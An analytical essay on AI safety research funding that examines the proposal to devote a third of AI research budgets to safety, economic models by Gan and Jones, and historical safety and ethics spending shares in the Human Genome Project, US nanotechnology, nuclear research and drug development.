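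Some retellings omit that the paper's minimum of one third applies to AI R&D budgets. The press release reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* calls for companies and funders to allocate at least a third of "their budgets". For a company that spends $100 billion a year, including $20 billion on AI research, the paper's minimum would be $6.7 billion. The press release's minimum would be $33 billion, which is more than the company spends on AI research altogether.

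Anthropic uses 6% of its research compute for safety. To reach a third, it would have to increase its safety compute nearly eightfold if its other research compute stayed the same, or cut that other compute by 29% if the total stayed fixed.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, so safety gets 9% of research compute. The laboratory could raise that share to a third in two ways. It could cut capabilities research to about 37% of its total compute and raise safety to 18%, which in Gan's model slows progress in capabilities by about 14%. Or it could keep capabilities research at 50% and raise safety to 25%, which would take 44% of the compute that customers now use.

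Gan finds that compute for safety research should come from customers if they can use more than about 37% of the compute that capabilities research frees when the most intense period of research ends, and that below this level some should come from capabilities research too. According to one company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. At that level, in his model, capabilities research is the better source even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Gan estimates that, in one scenario, using more of the safety compute early and taking it all from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those starting risks are assumptions. The model also assumes that safety knowledge depends on safety's share of compute, so it can't show that the share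 is what matters.

### Jones's estimate of the right amount

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a life rather than from AI budgets. He uses $10 million, the figure American government agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

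His model assumes that AI will arrive whatever happens, and that it brings a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of, say, ten years. Spending during the period lowers the risk:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, n is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at a half, and gives no weight to future generations. He then finds the level of spending at which another dollar of safety is worth as much as the consumption people give up for it.

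| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The result averaged 8.1% of GDP, was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and was zero in 33%. Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, this would be the case if the risk were 0.1%.

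Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. If all ten years of cost were included, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

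That correction makes the answer depend much more on the size of the risk. Jones calls 1% conservative and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the baseline's other values and all ten years of cost included, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. Under the same assumptions, it is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. The case for spending hundreds of billions therefore looks sound at the researchers' median estimate but doubtful at 1%.

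The abstract of Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, or about 90% of the world's private AI investment in 2025. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post that draws on the estimate, claims that the shortfall is more than a thousandfold. It gives a range of 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The lower figure is about 530 times the $550 million that eleven funders gave in 2025, so the claim depends on using the upper end or counting fewer funders. The claim also leaves out what companies spend on safety.

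### Should the share be higher?

A critic can accept the corrected ratios and still doubt that safety's share is too low, because the need for safety work may not grow with the size of the AI field. Semafor's reporter thought 30,000 safety papers in five years sounded like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety came out before the Model T. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the main problems by themselves, and that new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, so each generation needs fresh tests. This is a good argument for tying spending on testing to the number and power of new models. It is weaker for theory or interpretability, where one good result can serve the whole industry.

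Aschenbrenner avoids the problem by using an absolute standard. He argued that all the effort put into alignment by 2023 would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution is little evidence about whether one exists. He called for billion-dollar projects, a demand that has no denominator and can be checked against a budget.

Ratios based on total investment or capital expenditure also count money for deployment. The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety avoids this problem. Deployment also isn't necessarily most of what a frontier company does, since the accounts Gan cites show one company using most of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers.

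The overlap between safety and capabilities work is a harder problem. Companies say that safety is built into all their work, and that they must build advanced systems to learn how to protect people from them. Sam Altman has said that more and more of OpenAI thinks about safety all the time. If all of this counts as safety work, a company can meet any target by relabeling what it already does. In Gan's model, fixing a safety share before anyone knows which methods work does little harm if safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, but the choice of share matters much more if it does. A minimum share therefore needs both a strict and a generous count of safety work.

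Some people think that no share would be enough. Semafor cites an argument that researchers can't understand or control a superintelligent system, and that only a pause in development would make AI safe. A reader of Aschenbrenner's post worried that talk of solving alignment encourages companies to go faster. Anyone who holds this view should want less capabilities research, which would raise safety's share even if the number of safety researchers stayed the same.

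Funding can also grow faster than a field can use it well. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but few great ones were working on the problem. A staff growing 30% a year takes about eight years to grow eightfold. Some people in the field also fear that large public budgets would reward work that only looks like progress, because alignment has few clear tests of success. Others answer that a large field discovers more than a small, careful one, even if the large one wastes money. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet), which both pay mainly for results. These concerns are a reason to raise minimum spending gradually, over several years. They apply less to compute, which a company can move to its existing safety teams within weeks.

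## What other technology programmes spent on safety and ethics research

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want a third of research budgets to go to AI safety and ethical use. No earlier technology programme with a published figure came close to that share. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to map and sequence human DNA, reserved 3% to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The American government spent 2% to 7% of its nanotechnology research funding on environmental, health and safety risks. Nanotechnology works with matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Nuclear power and medicine are harder to compare because their safety work is mixed with other work.

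| Programme | Who paid | What counted | How the share arose | Did it rise as the technology grew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | US government, through two agencies | Research on ethical, legal and social effects | Set in advance | The money did, but the rule held the share roughly steady |
| US nanotechnology research | US government, through more than a dozen agencies | Research mainly on health, safety and environmental risks | Measured afterwards | Yes until 2013, but it was far lower by 2023 |
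| Nuclear fission research | Governments, the European Union and companies | Often no separate safety category | Measured afterwards, where anyone measures it | Unclear |
| Drug development | Mostly companies | Tests of safety and effectiveness together | Law requires the tests but sets no share | Testing grows with the number of drugs |

### The Human Genome Project's 3% to 5%

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, set the share himself, and no committee had worked out how much the research would cost. Juengst (2009) recounts in *Self-Critical Federal Science* that Watson set aside 3% to 5% of the new project's budget when he answered a reporter's question at a press conference on 1 October 1988. The paper quotes him as saying, "We should devote real money to discussing these issues."

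The two agencies running the project, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, set up a working group on ethics in January 1989, and the NIH asked for the first research applications that March. The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Its director later said it began "almost as an afterthought", according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (2014). In 1993 Congress made Watson's promise law by requiring at least 5% of the NIH's part of the project to go to ELSI research.

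The early sums were small in dollars. The Scientist's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* put the Human Genome Project's budget at $53 million, the next budget request at $128 million, and the eventual cost at about $3 billion. At 3% to 5%, ELSI would have received $1.6 million to $2.7 million at first, $3.8 million to $6.4 million under the request, and $90 million to $150 million over the whole project. These amounts are calculated from the percentages, not taken from the agencies' accounts. The 1993 law covered only the NIH, so the total would have reached $150 million only if the Department of Energy had also spent 5%.

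ELSI funded work that AI researchers would mostly call ethics or governance. Its goals for 1998 to 2003, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* reproduces, included studying how genetic information enters health care, how race, ethnicity and income affect people's use and understanding of it, and how it bears on philosophical and religious views. The research was about what employers, doctors and others might do with the results of DNA sequencing, not about dangers from the sequencing itself, so ELSI is closer to AI ethics than to alignment.

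*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) credits the ELSI programme with helping to create a global field of study. Its influence on policy was less clear. According to Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, Paul Billings of Stanford thought ELSI had fallen short of creating a "regulatory arena", and some companies and institutions were setting up their own ethics groups to handle policy questions the programme had left open.

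The Joint NIH/DOE Committee, which the two agencies appointed to evaluate ELSI, concluded that the working group's responsibilities were "much too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It also objected that the group, as a subcommittee of the agencies' research advisory bodies, ranked too low for its intended role. Setting aside a larger percentage would not have fixed either problem. The set-aside guaranteed that scholars would study the questions, but it did not require regulators or legislators to act on the answers.

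### Nanotechnology's safety line

Nanotechnology has the best yearly data on safety spending. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, coordinates the American government's nanotechnology research and reports the spending to Congress by category. It has no central fund. Each agency sets its own nanotechnology budget, and officials add the budgets up afterwards, so the safety share results from many separate decisions.

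The figures below combine the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) with the initiative's own documents, including the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Years are US fiscal years, which start the previous October.

| Year | Safety line ($ million) | Whole initiative ($ million) | Safety share |
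|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 38 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 48 | 1,424 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 68 | 1,554 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 75 | 1,702 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90 | 1,913 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88 | 1,847 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 110 | 1,857 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115 | 1,550 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 102 | 1,574 | 6.5% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 99 | 1,488 | 6.6% |
| 2016 (request) | 105 | 1,495 | 7.0% |
| 2023 | 53 | 2,162 | 2.4% |
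| 2024 | 54 | 2,248 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49 | 2,122 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 16 | 1,449 | 1.1% |

The 2009 row leaves out $511 million in one-off economic stimulus money, of which $12 million went to safety. The initiative's annual budget supplements have the figures for the years between 2016 and 2023.

At first, safety research grew faster than the rest of the initiative. Between 2006 and 2010 the total budget rose 42%, while the safety budget more than doubled, to $90 million. If its share of the total had stayed constant, the safety budget would have been about $54 million in 2010.

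The jump in 2013 is much less impressive. Safety funding rose by only $5 million that year, while the total fell, mostly because the Defense Department cut its nanotechnology budget from $426 million to $170 million. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, safety's share would have risen from 5.9% to 6.2%, not to 7.4%. Falling investment also raised the ratio of AI safety grants to AI investment in 2023.

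Between 2015 and 2024 the initiative's funding grew by 51%, while its safety funding fell by 45%. Had safety kept its 2015 share, it would have received about $149 million in 2024, nearly three times the actual $54 million. Its share fell partly because the total grew. The NIH and the Defense Department supplied about three quarters of that growth, and NASA began to include work that it had not reported before. But growth in the total does not explain the $45 million fall in safety funding. Cuts at the Environmental Protection Agency explain at most a quarter of it, because the agency's whole nanotechnology budget fell by about $11 million.

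For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the initiative's funding by 32% and its safety funding by 68%. The request included no money for nanotechnology at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies risks to workers and had been spending $8 million to $11 million a year on it. Actual spending can differ from the request. For 2011, the government requested $117 million for safety research, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010), but the agencies spent $88 million.

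The category has also changed, so the first and last rows don't measure quite the same thing. Until 2007 the categories grouped safety with education and other social questions. In 2014 the initiative cut its categories from eight to five and began to report some safety work under its priority projects, such as sensors and solar energy. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* uses the current category, "responsible development", for agencies' safety plans. That makes it a reasonable continuation of the older line, but a rise or fall of a few tenths of a point across these changes is weak evidence of a real change in spending.

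### What the auditors found

US senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review spending on nanotechnology safety research. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*, they feared there was too little of it and could not tell how much there was. For *Nanotechnology* (2012), GAO read the descriptions of 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as safety research in 2010. It could not tell whether the main purpose of 43 of them (18%) was to study risks. Some of these 43 were meant to find ways to clean up pollution with nanomaterials, detect germs or improve medical images.

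The 43 doubtful projects had received about $15 million, and removing them lowers safety's 2010 share from 4.7% to about 3.9%. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, accounted for 20 of them. Its officials told the auditors that they reported any project with some relevance to safety, although the definition covered only research "primarily directed at" it.

Agencies also differed over how to split a project with several purposes, and some reported the money they were authorised to spend while others reported what they had committed. The NIH found its safety projects with a computerised keyword search, which missed at least one. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) called for better guidance on reporting, but by February 2012 the agencies still had no written guidance beyond the one-sentence definition. If government accountants with a legal duty to report disagreed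 this much about 236 projects, a company's unaudited figure for AI safety could easily be off by a similar amount.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative counted safety spending more broadly when describing its work to the public. Its *Nanotechnology 101* put safety at nearly 10% of the 2017 request by including relevant parts of the priority projects, whereas the narrower line had been 7% of the request a year earlier. It also put total safety spending for 2006 to 2015 at more than $1 billion. The yearly lines for those years add up to only about $845 million, even with the stimulus money, so the larger figure probably includes projects that also had another purpose.

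Critics also argued over which budget to measure safety spending against. Merzbacher, an official who defended the initiative's budget in EHS Today's *Official*, said the whole budget might not be "the right denominator", because much of the money went to work such as nanoelectronics that posed no real health risk. She had a point, but leaving out the entire 2006 category for devices and systems, which covers much more than electronics, only raises safety's share from 2.8% to 3.7%. Counts of AI papers have the same problem on a larger scale.

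The percentage spent on safety could not show whether the money was enough. In *NNI's new strategy*, Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund wrote that the government's 2008 safety strategy listed 246 projects but still lacked key elements of a full strategy. The National Research Council, which reviews the initiative under the law that governs it, published its own strategy for research on the risks of nanomaterials in 2012. GAO found that the government's revised 2011 strategy still did not adequately estimate the cost of the necessary research, and recommended that officials do so. Without such an estimate, Congress could not compare safety spending with the need for it, and people argued instead about whether 5% was a lot.

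### Nuclear research

Public budgets for nuclear research are large and well documented, but their main categories don't always show how much went to safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) divided the 2010–2015 budget of Euratom, the European nuclear research programme, into nine categories, none of which was safety. Fusion, which tries to get energy by joining atoms and had no commercial power stations, received $9.7 billion, or 90% of the budget. Fission, the process that existing nuclear plants use, received about $1.06 billion.

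The budget category closest to safety was waste management and decommissioning, which received $161 million. That was 15% of the fission budget, but only 1.5% of the total once fusion is included. Reactor technology and "crosscutting" work, which probably included most research on preventing accidents, made up 60% of the fission budget. Safety could therefore have been a small part of fission research or more than half of it.

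The International Energy Agency collects more detailed figures through a questionnaire on governments' energy research. It asks governments to break the figures down by technology, with four further levels of detail below broad headings such as nuclear (IEA, 2025). Calculating safety's share would mean adding up the lower-level figures for each country and checking which governments had reported them. According to its guide to the data, the IEA's totals for groups of countries include estimates where figures are missing.

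Totals for nuclear research do not show how accidents changed spending on safety. Nuclear power's share of Japan's public energy research budget fell from 69% to 36% over 20 years, according to Modern Power Systems, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster happened during that period. But those percentages cover all nuclear research, including work on new reactors. The share could also have fallen because Japan spent more on other kinds of energy.

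An accident can raise safety's share of research spending without raising safety spending much. Suppose a government responds to an accident by cutting its annual fission research budget from $1 billion to $600 million and raising the safety portion from $100 million to $120 million. Safety's share doubles from 10% to 20%, although safety spending rises by only a fifth. A history of nuclear safety research therefore needs both the amounts and the shares for several years before and after an accident, and should make clear whether the figures include upgrades that plant operators pay for.

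### Why medicine has no useful safety share

Drug development probably involves more safety testing than any of the other programmes, but an estimate of the share of its spending that goes to safety would mean little. The same trial usually supplies the evidence for both safety and effectiveness. American law also requires regulators to evaluate the two in relation to each other, as the Department of Health and Human Services pointed out to GAO's auditors. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill, for example, may be acceptable in a cancer treatment.

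Suppose a company spends $10 million on a small first trial to find a safe dose of a drug, and $90 million on later trials that record both benefits and side effects. Safety is 10% of the cost if only the first trial counts, 55% if half the cost of the later trials is added, and 100% if every trial that tests safety counts. All three figures could be defended, but none would show whether the drug was safe.

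GAO's auditors had this problem with the nanotechnology budget, where they could not tell how much of the work in some projects on new medicines concerned safety and how much concerned effectiveness. The problem also affects the long-term trend. Research on nanotechnology for diagnosing and treating disease includes toxicity tests, but the official safety budget line generally excludes these projects. As the NIH's part of the initiative grew, some safety work may have moved into projects that the line does not count.

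Medicine is a good guide to the testing that AI developers do before they release a model and the monitoring afterwards. If a law required such tests for every powerful model, spending on them would rise with the number of models, and nobody would need to set a percentage. The useful questions would then be whether the tests were good enough and whether a failed test could stop a release. It is a poor guide to research on methods that don't exist yet, such as ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, because requiring tests does not fund the research needed to invent them.

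### Which comparisons with AI are fair

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* recommends the Human Genome Project as a model for AI, in preference to the more common comparison with nuclear weapons. It cites the 5% for ELSI as one reason the project succeeded. It also claims that ELSI addressed and mitigated the ethical and legal concerns, a stronger claim than Billings or the agencies' own committee would have accepted.

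The larger difficulty is that the genome project had public funders who could require that a share of the budget be set aside. Watson could reserve part of a budget he ran, and Congress could make this compulsory because it supplied the money. Most money for AI comes from investors and companies' own profits, and nobody can reserve 5% of it. In this respect AI is more like nanotechnology, where many organisations made their own spending decisions and someone added up the amounts later, except that most AI organisations are private and don't publish the figures.

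Applying the genome project's percentage to AI investment is not very meaningful, because the project's budget paid for research, which is only part of what AI investment covers. Five per cent of private investment in AI in 2025 would be about $17 billion, about 31 times what the eleven main safety funders gave.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference for nanotechnology. In 2009, the safety line was 4.4% of the US government's nanotechnology research budget, but 0.08% of the value of products that used nanotechnology in the United States, which was about $91 billion according to an estimate that GAO cites. Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 were 0.10% of private AI investment. The 0.08% and 0.10% aren't strictly comparable, because product sales are not the same as investment. Even so, most of the gap between AI's 0.10% and nanotechnology's 4.4% would come from comparing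 a commercial total with a research budget.

Public research budgets are a closer match, and the NSF allows a direct comparison. It spent $28.6 million on the responsible development of nanotechnology in 2023 and 2024, which was 3.1% of its nanotechnology budget. That was nearly twice the $15 million of public money that its dedicated AI safety programme had over the same two years. The AI figure is probably too low, because the NSF can also fund work on fairness or reliability through other grants.

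Comparisons between countries often break the same rule. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compares the budgets of public AI safety institutes relative to private AI investment. By that measure, a government's spending looks low whenever its country's start-ups raise a lot of money. The comparison also assumes that the European Union's budget, which has no stated duration, covers five years.

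For private AI, the best comparison is with a company's research budget. Anthropic's one-week figure of about 6% of research compute for safety is within nanotechnology's range of 2% to 7%. But nanotechnology's figures covered whole years and many agencies, and outside auditors checked them. If auditors doubted the same share of Anthropic's safety work as GAO did of the nanotechnology projects, the 6% would fall to about 5%.

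Comparisons also have to match the type of research. ELSI is most comparable to AI ethics and governance. Nanotechnology safety research, which studied whether the materials themselves cause harm, is closer to AI safety in the broad sense. None of these programmes had a category for the risk that the technology would act against its makers, so they offer no precedent for alignment research.

A technology's age also matters, as Semafor's comparison with early car safety suggests. The genome project set its share for ethics research before most of the sequencing began. Nanotechnology's safety share peaked about twelve years after the initiative started and then fell, even though products were already on sale. AI safety's share could follow either pattern, so a single year's figure from an older programme is a weak benchmark.

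The older programmes offer some evidence on whether a fixed minimum helps. A 5% floor like the genome project's would have required about $72 million for safety in the 2026 nanotechnology request, which contained $15.5 million. A floor protects research when a government or company loses interest, but it also gives people a reason to label other work as safety research. GAO found doubtful labels in nanotechnology even without a floor. The proposal to set aside a third of AI research budgets would make mislabelling much more tempting.
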